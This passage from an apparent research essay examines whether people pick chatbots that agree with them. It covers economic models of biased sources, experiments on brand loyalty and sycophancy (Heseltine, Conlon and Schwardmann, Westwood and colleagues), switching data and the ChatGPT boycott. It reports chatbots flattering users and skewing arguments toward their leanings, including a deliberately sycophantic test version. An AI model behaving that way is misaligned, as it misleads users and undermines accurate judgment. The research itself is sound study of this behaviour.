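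$$P(\text{agree} \mid \text{good}) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74,$$
$$P(\text{agree} \mid \text{poor}) = 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56.$$

The user thinks A is probably true, so they should expect a good chatbot to agree more often. Agreement raises the chance that the chatbot is good from 50% to 0.74/(0.74 + 0.56), or 57%. Disagreement lowers it to 0.26/(0.26 + 0.44), or 37%. A user who wants only accurate answers should prefer the chatbot that agreed.

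The effect grows with the user's confidence. Someone who is 95% sure of A should put the chance that a disagreeing chatbot is good at only about 25%, while someone with no opinion learns nothing about the chatbot's quality from either answer. This reasoning is sound if the user's confidence is justified. If it isn't, the user marks down good chatbots for being right. A second user who is just as sure of B reaches the opposite verdict on the same chatbots. Gentzkow and Shapiro were mainly concerned with the effect on news outlets, which can improve their reputation for quality by slanting reports towards what readers already believe. Later models of competing outlets start from the same incentive.

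This could explain the oddest result in Iyengar and Hahn's experiment, which is that Republicans chose travel stories with the Fox logo. A travel story rarely challenges anyone's politics, so they had little to defend themselves against. But if years of agreeing with Fox on politics had convinced them that it was a competent news organization, they would trust its travel stories too. Habit would also explain the result, and Iyengar and Hahn suggest it as part of the answer.

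Randall Calvert gave a different reason in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985). In his argument, the user knows exactly how good each adviser is and still does better with one who shares the user's leaning.

The same user, 80% sure of A, now has to decide between A and B. An even-handed adviser is right 75% of the time, whichever is true. If the adviser says A, the user sticks with A. If the adviser says B, the user's confidence in A falls to 57%, which is still above half, so the user sticks with A. The advice never changes the decision, so the user is right 80% of the time with or without it.

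A second adviser reads the same evidence but leans towards A and says B only when the evidence for it is strong. This adviser says B in 38% of the cases where B is true and in only 5% of the cases where A is true. When the adviser says B, the user's confidence in A drops to 34%, and the user switches to B. The user's decision is then right in $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.38 = 0.836$ of all cases, or about 84%. An adviser who leans towards B would be as useless to this user as the even-handed one.

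| Adviser | Says B when B is true | Says B when A is true | User's confidence in A after hearing "B" | User's decision is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 75% | 25% | 57% | 80% |
| Leans towards A | 38% | 5% | 34% | 84% |
| Leans towards B | 95% | 62% | 72% | 80% |

If A and B were equally likely, the adviser who leans towards A would be right about 67% of the time and the even-handed one 75%. The lean is valuable because advice that goes against it is strong evidence. A conservative who hears Fox News criticize a Republican president learns more than they would from the same criticism on MSNBC. By the same logic, someone 80% sure of B should choose the adviser who leans towards B, so two people who care only about the truth can end up with different advisers.

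Wing Suen showed in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (2004) that people who keep following this strategy can become more confident in a mistaken belief even if they weigh every answer correctly. An adviser who leans towards A usually says A, and each such answer makes the user a little surer. In the example, confidence rises from 80% to 86% after one such answer and to 90% after a second based on fresh evidence. Even a "B" from the same adviser would then no longer change the user's decision, and the user would do better with an adviser who leans further towards A. If B is true, there is a 38% chance that the original adviser will say A twice in a row.

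In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Matthew Gentzkow, Michael Wong and Allen Zhang model people who judge each source's accuracy by comparing its reports with their own reasoning, without realizing that their reasoning is slightly biased. Suppose, as an invented example, that two chatbots are each right 75% of the time, but one makes all its mistakes in the left's favor and the other makes all its mistakes in the right's. A left-leaning user's hunches are right 80% of the time when the truth favors the left and 60% when it favors the right. Over many questions, this user agrees with the first chatbot 65% of the time and the second 55% of the time. If the user believes their hunches are right 70% of the time whichever side the truth favors, they will infer from those rates that the first chatbot is 88% accurate and the second only 63%.

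Asking more questions doesn't correct the error, because the rates of agreement stay the same. Comparing several chatbots every time wouldn't correct it either. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang find that people who see a range of sources can end up disagreeing about as much as people who see only like-minded ones, because they trust the sources differently.

Under all these arguments, a truth-seeker and someone who wants comfort may pick the same chatbot, so it is hard to infer motives from behavior. But in both the 2006 model and Calvert's, people have more reason to choose an agreeing source the surer they are, whereas Hart and colleagues found that the preference for agreement was about twice as strong among people with low confidence as among those with high confidence. This suggests that the search for truth explains only part of the preference and that some people may want reassurance. The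 evidence is imperfect because Hart and colleagues counted things like a good mood or flattering feedback as signs of confidence.

### From news outlets to chatbots

People comparing two chatbots' answers probably prefer the one that agrees with them, since the same preference appeared with speeches, news articles and ChatGPT's own arguments. A good starting guess is that, on a political question, about seven in ten would choose the agreeing answer if the two seemed equally useful.

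Much less of the research carries over to how people come to face such a choice. News readers choose among headlines that hint at the content, but chatbot users have to read an answer before they know whether they like it, unless they rely on the chatbot's reputation. A reputation can mislead, as conservative users of Truth Search would have found. Chatbot users therefore have to do most of their selecting after they have seen the disagreeing answer, when the avoidance Festinger described would come too late to protect them from it.

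Because a chatbot answers on demand, its users can also ask for more than a verdict. Calvert's and Suen's arguments depend on an adviser who reduces the evidence to "A" or "B". If the adviser provides the evidence itself, a user can decide how much of it to require, and the adviser's lean stops being useful. The tenant could ask any of the chatbots for the best studies on both sides. Someone who demands a one-word verdict loses this advantage and, as in Calvert's argument, has a reason to prefer the chatbot that shares their politics.

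Most people also choose a chatbot for other tasks, which makes them less likely to judge its quality by whether it agrees with them. They can check whether its code runs, for example, without relying on their opinions. If such experience has already made the user in the first example 90% sure that the chatbot is good, one disagreement lowers that only to 84%, whereas a newcomer's confidence falls from 50% to 37%. This assumes that users expect a chatbot that is good at code to be good at politics too. Some may decide that it is excellent at programming but gives foolish answers about politics, and use a second chatbot for those questions.

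Sycophancy has no close equivalent in a newspaper, which prints the same article for every reader. If poor chatbots simply agree with whatever the user says, agreement is no longer a sign of quality. Suppose the poor chatbot in the first example agrees every time instead of 56% of the time. Agreement then lowers the chance that the chatbot is good from 50% to 43%, and a single disagreement proves that it is good. The West Virginia voter who called ChatGPT a people pleaser seems to have understood something like this. Users who haven't noticed will keep trusting a chatbot more each time it agrees with them, so they will tend to trust the most sycophantic one most.

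## Whether people pick the chatbot that agrees with them

The guess that seven in ten people would choose the answer that agrees with them is based mostly on studies of speeches, articles and headlines. Results from experiments with chatbots are more mixed. Democrats and Republicans choose different chatbots when they can pick from several. But people don't seem to want a chatbot that agrees with them more than the usual ones do, and members of both parties give their highest ratings to political answers they see as neutral.

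### Choosing among four chatbots

Michael Heseltine, Christopher Bail, Petter Törnberg, Michelle Schimmel and Christopher Barrie ran the most direct test in *Political identity drives choice of large language models* (2026). They had 1,884 US participants judge answers from four AI systems, including Grok and Claude, and later choose one when accurate answers would earn them money. They randomly varied whether people saw the systems' real names or neutral labels, and whether political or general-knowledge questions came first. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues restate the study's main figures in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026).

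Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The parties' choices differed by 10.3 percentage points in the first task and by 19.9 points in the later, paid one. To see how strong a preference this is, imagine only two chatbots, one leaning each way, and suppose that a share $p$ of each party picks the one on its own side. The gap between the parties is then

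$$g = p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1,$$

so the two gaps correspond to about 55% and 60% of people picking their own side's chatbot. If seven in ten had done so, the gap would have been 40 points.

The preference may be weaker than in the older studies because chatbots' answers differ less than the opposing titles psychologists offered. Participants may also have cared about how clear or thorough the answers were. Törnberg and colleagues point out that the same gap could come from people caring a lot about small political differences or a little about large ones.

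The gap was almost twice as large in the paid task, even though paying for accuracy should discourage people from choosing a chatbot because its answers are comforting. This fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, in which a confident user paid for accuracy would have no reason to leave a source that agrees with them. But the payment may not have caused the increase, because participants made the paid choice after seeing more of each system's answers. Researchers can also pay for accuracy only on questions that have a right answer. The 19.9-point gap therefore measures which chatbot people trust on facts, which may differ from the one they would consult about rent control.

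Participants were also loyal. In 71% of cases they returned to a system they had preferred before, compared with the 25% one would expect if they had picked among four at random. Törnberg and colleagues convert the share of repeat choices $p$ into a bonus $\rho$ that the previously chosen system enjoys over the other three:

$$\rho = \ln\frac{3p}{1-p}.$$

They report a bonus of 1.72 when names were hidden and 2.31 when names were shown. Solving for $p$ gives repeat-choice rates of about 65% and 77%. Showing names therefore added about 12 percentage points, but most of the loyalty was there without them. That loyalty could have come from political fit or from better answers.

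The same comparison would show how much of the partisan gap is due to names. If the gap were 15 points with names and 5 without, for example, reputation would account for 10 of the 15. Törnberg and colleagues break down only the repeat choices this way, so their figures don't show whether Republicans chose Grok because of what it wrote or because Elon Musk owns it.

The gap may also partly reflect other differences between Democrats and Republicans, since the researchers did not assign people to parties. *The Politics of AI*, for example, reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for education. Some of the Democrats who picked Claude by name may have known it from their jobs.

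### Whether users want more agreement than they already get

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann ran an experiment with 1,510 US adults, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). The experiment did not involve brand names. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to invest some money, or how much tax a household owes. Participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes first.

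The chatbot came in two versions. One had instructions that imitated the style of ChatGPT, and the other had the same instructions plus a request to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Both ran on either GPT-5.2 or the older GPT-4o, chosen at random. Over the ten decisions, every participant used both versions and made at least three decisions without a chat.

Another language model then searched the conversations for arguments on each side. In an average conversation, 62% of the arguments supported the participant's leaning with the ordinary chatbot, compared with 77% with the more sycophantic version. The sycophantic version also agreed with participants more and flattered them more in all thirty tasks.

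After each conversation, participants rated its usefulness and enjoyability on five-point scales. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation, and one of these choices took effect for a random 1% of participants. Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These effects are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant, but they are hard to reconcile with a strong preference for extra agreement. The underlying model had a larger effect, with participants 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o.

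Participants may have preferred the ordinary chatbot because they learned more from it. The more sycophantic version mentioned fewer facts and gave the correct answer less often in tasks that had one. Talking to the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy on those tasks by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat.

The ordinary chatbot also brought people closer together. Without a chat, those who leaned towards a higher number ended up about 1.03 standard deviations above those who leaned towards a lower one. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. The more sycophantic version narrowed it by only 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The extra sycophancy therefore cancelled most of the convergence, but it didn't drive people further apart than they would have been without advice.

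Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 82% predicted that the ordinary chatbot would widen the gap. Instead, it narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the effect was at least marginally significant in only 10. The only marginally significant widening was on a question about how much participants would pay for two bags of coffee.

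Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect a chatbot to take their side and adjust for this. Suppose a chatbot's honest suggestion is to give the stranger $1.50, but it says $1.80 to people who lean towards generosity and $1.20 to people who don't. Users who know that it shifts its advice 30 cents towards their view can work out the honest figure, and both groups move towards $1.50. If the chatbot starts shifting its advice by 70 cents and users still adjust for only 30, the generous infer $1.90 and the others $1.10, so they converge less. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, which is consistent with this explanation. However, frequent users differ from other people in many ways, and the analysis of mechanisms was exploratory.

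These results seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose participants trusted a sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. But Conlon and Schwardmann used an ordinary chatbot for comparison, and they describe the comparison model in the Cheng study as anti-sycophantic. Both findings can be right if people like moderate agreement and lose interest when a chatbot goes beyond it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already be close to the preferred level. They didn't test a version less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so their experiment can't show whether users would miss the agreement they get now.

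The choice in the study also differs considerably from choosing between ChatGPT and Gemini. Participants decided whether to keep a chatbot or take an unknown replacement, without comparing two answers to the same question. In 24 of the 30 tasks, their decisions could affect what somebody earned, which gave many of them a reason to value good advice over pleasant advice. A user who asks whether the voting age should be 16 loses no money by accepting an agreeable answer.

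### How much 102 other models agree with the user

To see whether their chatbot was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent a standard set of 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. The set had one message for each leaning on each of the thirty decisions. The models included GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

All 102 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. About 74% were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than its more sycophantic version. Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend since 2024, which suggests that competition hasn't yet pushed providers towards more agreement. In 27% of cases, the grading model found no arguments for either side. The researchers counted those cases as evenly balanced, which pulls the scores towards the middle, so some models may be more one-sided than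 they appear.

A user who reveals a leaning can therefore expect nearly any chatbot to offer mostly supportive arguments, at least on decisions like these. Our tenant asked whether rent control works without saying what answer they hoped for. People who ask this way are more exposed to a model's slant, so they are more likely to get a disappointing answer and switch to a competitor.

### Rating political answers without names

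Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall wrote the political questions that the Washington Post reused. They asked 10,007 Americans to rate models' answers and collected 180,126 ratings, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Raters compared pairs of anonymous answers from 24 models. They said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and in which direction, as Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

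Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that raters thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. Models from xAI, the maker of Grok, had the second strongest.

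Judging by this ranking, a Republican who compared the anonymous answers would have had less political reason to pick Grok than Gemini. The Republican preference for Grok over Claude in Heseltine's experiment may therefore owe a good deal to Grok's name. But the ratings date from 2025, and by June 2026 Grok gave more right-leaning answers than the other five models in the Post's test, so Heseltine's participants may have been reacting to a real difference that the earlier raters couldn't have seen.

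Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance. The resulting answers more often contained words such as "balance" and "complex". Raters saw less slant in them, considered them better and were more likely to trust them. Raters also said they were more likely to use the model that produced them, an increase the researchers call modest and report specifically for Republicans.

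Most of the models leaned left to begin with, so the instruction to be neutral moved their answers closer to what Republicans believe. A Republican who liked the result may have valued the balance or may have found more to agree with, so this preference doesn't establish that people want fairness. Democrats provide a better test because a more neutral answer usually gives them less to agree with.

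Hall reports such a test in *AI's Political Architecture*, using ratings of later models. Democrats and Republicans each rated answers slanted toward their own side higher than the other party did. But both parties, and independents, gave clearly higher ratings to answers that counted as unslanted. Partisans therefore appeared to prefer a balanced answer even to one that favored their own side.

How well this holds depends on what "unslanted" means. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in each of the five major models, and Democrats saw left-wing slant in only three. People who consider their own opinions moderate may see an answer that shares them as neutral, so their preference for neutrality may partly be a preference for agreement. Raters were asked to look for bias, so they may also have marked answers down for it more than they would in daily life. Rating a chatbot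 highly is also different from choosing to use it, since a conservative can admire Gemini's balance and still use Grok.

A chatbot seems to lose some influence when people see it as unfair. In an experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in LLMs reduces persuasive abilities*, warnings about political bias led members of both parties to see more bias towards the other side. The warnings reduced how persuasive people found the chatbot by 0.31 standard deviations and their willingness to use AI to challenge their own beliefs by 0.20, but reduced their general trust in chatbots by only 0.10. If real reputations have the same effect, a conservative who hears that ChatGPT is left-wing may keep using it for recipes but stop asking it for a second opinion on politics.

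### Brand, agreement, flattery and fairness

The experiments appear to disagree partly because they changed different things. Heseltine and his colleagues varied whether people saw brand names, Conlon and Schwardmann varied how strongly a chatbot backed the user, and Westwood, Grimmer and Hall varied how neutral the answers were.

| Possible attraction | Main evidence | What else could explain it |
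|---|---|---|
| Own side's brand | Names raised repeat choices from about 65% to 77% | Familiarity with a name, whatever its politics |
| Agreement on substance | The parties' choices differed by 10.3 and 19.9 points | Brand, or other differences between the parties |
| Flattery | Users slightly preferred the less sycophantic chatbot | The more flattering one also gave fewer facts |
| Perceived fairness | Both parties rated unslanted answers highest | Agreement that passes for neutrality |

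Someone can want agreement on substance and still dislike flattery. A tenant might welcome a good argument for rent control but be irritated to hear that the question was brilliant. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Sun and Wang on attitudes to self-driving cars, in which a chatbot that agreed without flattering gained trust. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own data, the balance of arguments predicted people's final decisions better than praise did. But their more sycophantic version both agreed more and praised more, so they can't tell which of the two put participants off.

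Agreement and fairness are also compatible, up to a point, since a balanced answer gives the tenant some support too, as Garrett's results suggested. The two preferences conflict only when a user has to choose between a balanced answer and one that agrees completely. Hall's ratings suggest that users would prefer the balanced answer, whereas the headline experiments suggest that many would choose the agreeing one. The difference may be partly because Hall's raters judged whole answers, while a headline shows which side an article is on but not how good its argument is.

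My best estimate would put brand and substance together at the 55% to 60% implied by Heseltine's gaps, well short of the older 70%.

Separating the effect of brand from that of substance would take an experiment that changes only one of them. Researchers could test the effect of brand by showing people the same answer under the names Grok and Claude. For substance, Törnberg and colleagues propose a blind choice between two copies of the same model, one trained on mostly Democratic feedback and the other on mostly Republican feedback. The copies would differ in little except their politics, so if Democrats and Republicans still chose different ones, they would have to be responding to the answers themselves.

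### Choosing a chatbot for moral questions

Eight of Conlon and Schwardmann's thirty decisions had a moral component. In one, participants could take prize money from the winner of a typing contest and give it to the loser, knowing that a coin flip might have decided the result. In another, they said how much they would support a policy that raised household incomes by $5,000 but caused 10% inflation. The ordinary chatbot reduced disagreement on the moral decisions about as much as on the others.

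Before some conversations, participants could say whether they would rather use the chatbot for the current decision or save it for a later one. They asked for it more often when the task was complex or had a correct answer, and less often when it involved a moral decision. If people behave this way outside the experiment, they will have fewer occasions to shop for agreement on moral questions than on factual ones.

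But views on dividing a small prize are unlikely to be part of anyone's identity the way views on abortion are, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on subjects tied to identity. Their figures on whether participants wanted to keep a chatbot also average all thirty tasks, which could hide a preference for agreement on the moral ones.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about a serious moral issue, the death penalty. The answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba was in favor of abolition because the death penalty gives people no second chance, and it left out victims' families and deterrence. Raters judged this answer left-leaning. They rated a Google model's answer neutral; it presented strong arguments on both sides. The raters assessed slant and quality, but they didn't have to decide which model to consult next.

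Cheng and colleagues came closer to personal morality by studying quarrels, but none of these experiments let people read several chatbots' answers to a moral question and then choose which chatbot to keep using. Paying participants for accuracy would not help in such an experiment, because the question would have no agreed answer. Researchers could instead ask people to bring a real dilemma, such as whether to report a colleague, and let them choose which of two chatbots to continue with after reading a first reply from each.

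## How often people switch chatbots or use several

In the experiments, researchers provided several chatbots. In ordinary use, people have to open a second chatbot themselves, and estimates of how many do so range from about one user in seven to four in five, mostly because they are based on different measures.

### How many people use more than one

Chatbot users in the US use about 2.3 chatbots on average, by the loosest measure, which counts any chatbot a person ever uses. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) gives the share of US adults who ever use each of seven chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot (17%) and Meta AI (14%). Those shares add up to 116%, and dividing that by the roughly half of adults who use any chatbot gives the average.

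Many people who have tried a second chatbot don't rely on it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 US chatbot users in June 2026 and found that four in five had tried a second one. Zou also asked which chatbot they mainly used for each of six kinds of task, such as coding, looking things up and personal advice, and about 43% named more than one. That 43% includes people who code with Claude and use ChatGPT for everything else. It would not include our tenant, who asked three chatbots the same question about rent control, if ChatGPT were their main chatbot for every kind of task.

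Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) uses phone tracking data and counts only people who opened an app at least five times in a month. By that standard, 86% of US users used one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026, 11% used two and 3% used three or more. The data leave out browser visits, so the true share using more than one chatbot is probably somewhat higher. By contrast, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) drew its respondents mainly from technology forums on Reddit, and most of them used chatbots every day.

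| What counts as using several | Who | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used two or more in the past six months | 170 tech-minded users in many countries, late 2025 | 82% |
| Ever tried a second one | US chatbot users, June 2026 | About 80% |
| Main chatbot differs by task | US chatbot users, June 2026 | About 43% |
| Opened two or more apps at least five times in a month | US app users, spring 2026 | 14% |

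The last two rows better indicate how many people regularly use a second chatbot. If the roughly eight million Americans who asked a chatbot for help choosing a candidate resemble other users, between 1.1 million and 3.4 million of them regularly use a second one. The number could be higher, because people with strong political views use chatbots more. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), an international survey, found that 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, compared with 16% of very left-wing people and 15% of very right-wing people. The institute attributes this partly to their greater interest in news.

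### How often people change their main chatbot

Mark Egan and three colleagues analyzed anonymized card payments by US consumers to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one of these services in April 2026, and that the providers kept between 20% and 45% of their paying customers over a year. If customers left at a steady rate, the providers would lose 6% to 13% of them every month.

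A customer who stops paying OpenAI may have moved to Google, gone back to a free plan or started paying in a way the card data don't capture. But Egan and his colleagues found that switching rose around major model releases. Lisa (2026) adds in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* that customers were far less loyal to any one provider than to AI in general. Paying for several services at once has become less common as the leading models have improved, which suggests that customers increasingly replace one chatbot with another instead of adding a second.

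Data from another company, PNC Bank, seem to point the other way. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that subscriptions are "getting stickier". Both findings can be right, since retention could be rising even if providers still lose most of their customers within a year.

People who don't pay for a chatbot seem to add new ones more often than they replace old ones. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business describes a study of app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. In it, major launches coincided with growth in the whole category and took few users from rivals. Apptopia compared how long people spent in their old chatbot in the 30 days before and after downloading a new one. Claude users who added ChatGPT, and Grok users who added ChatGPT or Claude, spent more time in the old app. Only ChatGPT users who added Claude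 spent less time in it, by 13.5%. People may download a second chatbot because they are getting more interested in AI, so these comparisons can't show what the download itself changed.

Few studies ask people whether they have changed their main chatbot. In Awan and colleagues' survey, 12 of 139 ChatGPT users (9%) said they had switched to it from another main chatbot, compared with 14 of 45 Claude users (31%). Eleven of those 14 came from ChatGPT. Most people start with ChatGPT, so most moves so far have been away from it.

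### The reasons people give

The most common reasons for switching chatbots or using several are quality and the task at hand. In a phone survey by Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission, reported in EconoTimes' *Taiwan Survey Finds 76.7% of Free AI Users Would Switch* (2026), 47% of users chose their main chatbot because its functions suited them. About 77% of those on free plans said they would move to another free service if quality fell. Zou found that Claude was the main chatbot for 7% of US users overall but for 33% of coding tasks.

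Price matters too, although the answers depend on the size of the proposed increase. In Taiwan, 76% of paying users said they would keep their subscription after a 10% rise. When Awan and colleagues asked paying ChatGPT users about a 25% rise, only 44% said they would keep their plan, and 20% said they would move to a competitor. These answers are hypothetical, and people often accept price rises they had said they would refuse.

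Among people who used Claude, 76% put it among their three most trusted providers, compared with 41% of those who had heard of it but didn't use it. Zou can't tell whether using Claude builds trust or whether people who already trust it are more likely to use it.

Surveys have paid little attention to politics as a reason for choosing a chatbot. Awan and colleagues had users rate nine reasons, and sharing the user's political views was not one of them. The closest was censorship and content policy, which was the top reason among the 26 Grok users, with an average rating of 3.69 out of 5. Some of them may have wanted right-leaning answers, but others probably wanted fewer refusals, since the respondents who complained about censorship mentioned blocked creative writing and needless refusals. When asked about their biggest frustration, 38 of 170 respondents named invented facts, 26 named censorship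 and only five named sycophancy.

Zou breaks down each chatbot's main users by age, sex and income, but not by party. Even a survey that did ask about party could be misleading. *The Politics of AI* found that Democrats' lead over Republicans in frequent AI use at work reverses when the comparison also accounts for occupation and industry. If a survey found that more Democrats than Republicans used Claude, their jobs might explain the difference, since Claude is popular for coding.

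### What it costs to switch

Money is the most visible cost of switching, but most people can switch for free. The main chatbots have free plans, and someone who pays for one can still try another's free version. Estimates of how many people pay vary widely. In Zou's survey, a quarter of ChatGPT users paid for it themselves. That would be about one in ten US adults, more than three times the share in the card data. The true share may be between the two estimates, because online panels probably attract keen users and card records miss some payments.

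Habit keeps many people from switching chatbots. A quarter of the Taiwanese users said they had stayed with their first AI tool out of habit. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5, while those who came to it from another chatbot rated theirs at 2.82. The first group may be used to how ChatGPT works, but it also excludes people who started with ChatGPT, disliked it and left. Participants in the experiments also showed habit, returning to a system they had preferred before in 71% of cases.

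Defaults make one chatbot easier to reach than the others. Most people first encounter AI through one dominant platform and a few phone assistants that depend on operating-system defaults, according to PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With*. Employers and schools also choose for people. In Zou's survey, only 28% of people with a paid version of Copilot paid for it themselves, so most of the rest had it through work or school. Early in 2026, Google began connecting Gemini to users' Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, and a user who relies on those connections can't take them to Claude.

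When people switched chatbots, the old one's stored memory of them used to be the hardest thing to replace. For *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten people in their twenties keep a diary of their chatbot use for four days and then interviewed them. Four sometimes stayed with a familiar chatbot because explaining themselves to a new one seemed too much trouble. A wildlife photographer said that Gemini "knows I'm crazy about birds" and that teaching Claude the same could take a whole day.

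Switching chatbots became much easier in March 2026. Anthropic made Claude's memory available to free users on March 2 and simplified importing from rivals, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported. Users paste a prompt from Anthropic into their old chatbot, which writes a summary of what it knows about them. They then paste the summary into Claude's settings. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* says this takes less than a minute.

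Google followed on March 26 with a similar tool and also let users upload their full chat history as a file. The tools were not yet available in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). Moving the full history is slower because the user must first request it from the old provider. The process can take up to a day, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

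Losing stored memory is now less of an obstacle to switching chatbots, while leaving Google's connected services has probably become harder. Neither change matters much for a one-off comparison, and importing memory could make the comparison less useful. If the imported summary mentions that the user rents and supports rent control, a sycophantic chatbot can agree with them from its first reply.

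### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

The best-documented wave of users leaving a chatbot was over military contracts, not the chatbot's answers. On Friday, February 27, 2026, Anthropic lost its contract with the Pentagon after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. President Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company". Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, with limits it said were similar to those Anthropic had wanted. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that an Instagram account called "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers after the news.

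*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) describes the reaction using data from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday to Saturday. From Saturday to Tuesday, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. One-star reviews rose 775% on Saturday. Claude climbed from 124th place in Apple's US App Store in late January to first, and on March 2 it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

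The 295% figure measures how fast uninstalls rose, not how many users ChatGPT lost. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) compares it with an "average daily churn of 9 per cent", but an app that lost 9% of its users every day would lose almost all of them within a month. The 9% appears to be the usual change in uninstalls from one day to the next.

The effect on use was much smaller. ChatGPT's US daily users fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but were only 2% below the previous week's level, so the usual weekend lull may explain much of the drop. Claude's US daily users grew by about 27% over the three days from Friday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, and if that ratio also held in the United States, Claude's gain equaled less than half a percent of ChatGPT's users.

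Any lasting effect is hard to isolate. ChatGPT's share of global chatbot users fell below 50% for the first time that March, according to Sensor Tower figures in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026). By the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4%, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. Google had no part in the Pentagon dispute, so Gemini's share suggests that ordinary competition was also reducing ChatGPT's lead.

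The people who quit ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal objected to what OpenAI had done as a company. They may have had no complaint about ChatGPT's answers on issues like rent control, which didn't change that weekend. In contrast, the users who protested when OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, were attached to how that model answered them. Boycotts can still sort users by politics. If mostly left-leaning users left ChatGPT over the deal, Claude's audience would have moved left without anyone shopping for agreement. Sensor Tower's published figures don't break down departing users by party.

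### The missing evidence on contested questions

No public dataset shows people taking a contested question from one chatbot to another after an answer they disliked. Card records show who paid which provider, and app trackers show which apps people opened, but neither includes what people asked. Collections of conversations such as WildChat include the questions but don't track users when they go to a competitor. Surveys have covered chatbots and tasks in general, but haven't followed individual questions across chatbots.

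The nearest evidence comes from people who compared chatbots to check for flattery rather than to find agreement. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analyzed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Some users had given Claude or Gemini a prompt that ChatGPT had praised and received criticism, which they took as a sign that ChatGPT was flattering them. But people who write about flattery on a forum are probably among those who dislike it most. The paper also found users coping with trauma or isolation who actively wanted affirmation and might be more willing to switch chatbots to get it.

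Pyo and colleagues' diary study had a similar result. Four of the ten participants checked one chatbot's answers with another, mainly to catch errors. Three participants tended to blame their own prompt when an answer disappointed them, and to rewrite it instead of switching chatbots.

A panel study could test whether people switch chatbots after getting answers they don't like. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) is a partial precedent. It used browsing records from home devices between 2021 and 2024, and inferred people's purposes in using ChatGPT from the websites they visited around the same time. Records like these could show someone going from ChatGPT to Gemini while reading about rent control, but not what ChatGPT had answered.

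The study would therefore need volunteers who let researchers record their questions and the answers in every chatbot they use, on phones as well as computers. A survey beforehand would establish their views. Researchers could then estimate

$$D = P(\text{ask elsewhere} \mid \text{disagreed}) - P(\text{ask elsewhere} \mid \text{agreed}),$$

where "agreed" and "disagreed" describe how the first answer compared with the user's view. People who routinely get a second opinion raise both probabilities about equally, so $D$ stays near zero for them. A positive $D$ would mean that disagreement itself sends people to a competitor. The records would also show whether they stopped at the first answer they liked, and how often they rephrased the question in the same chatbot instead.

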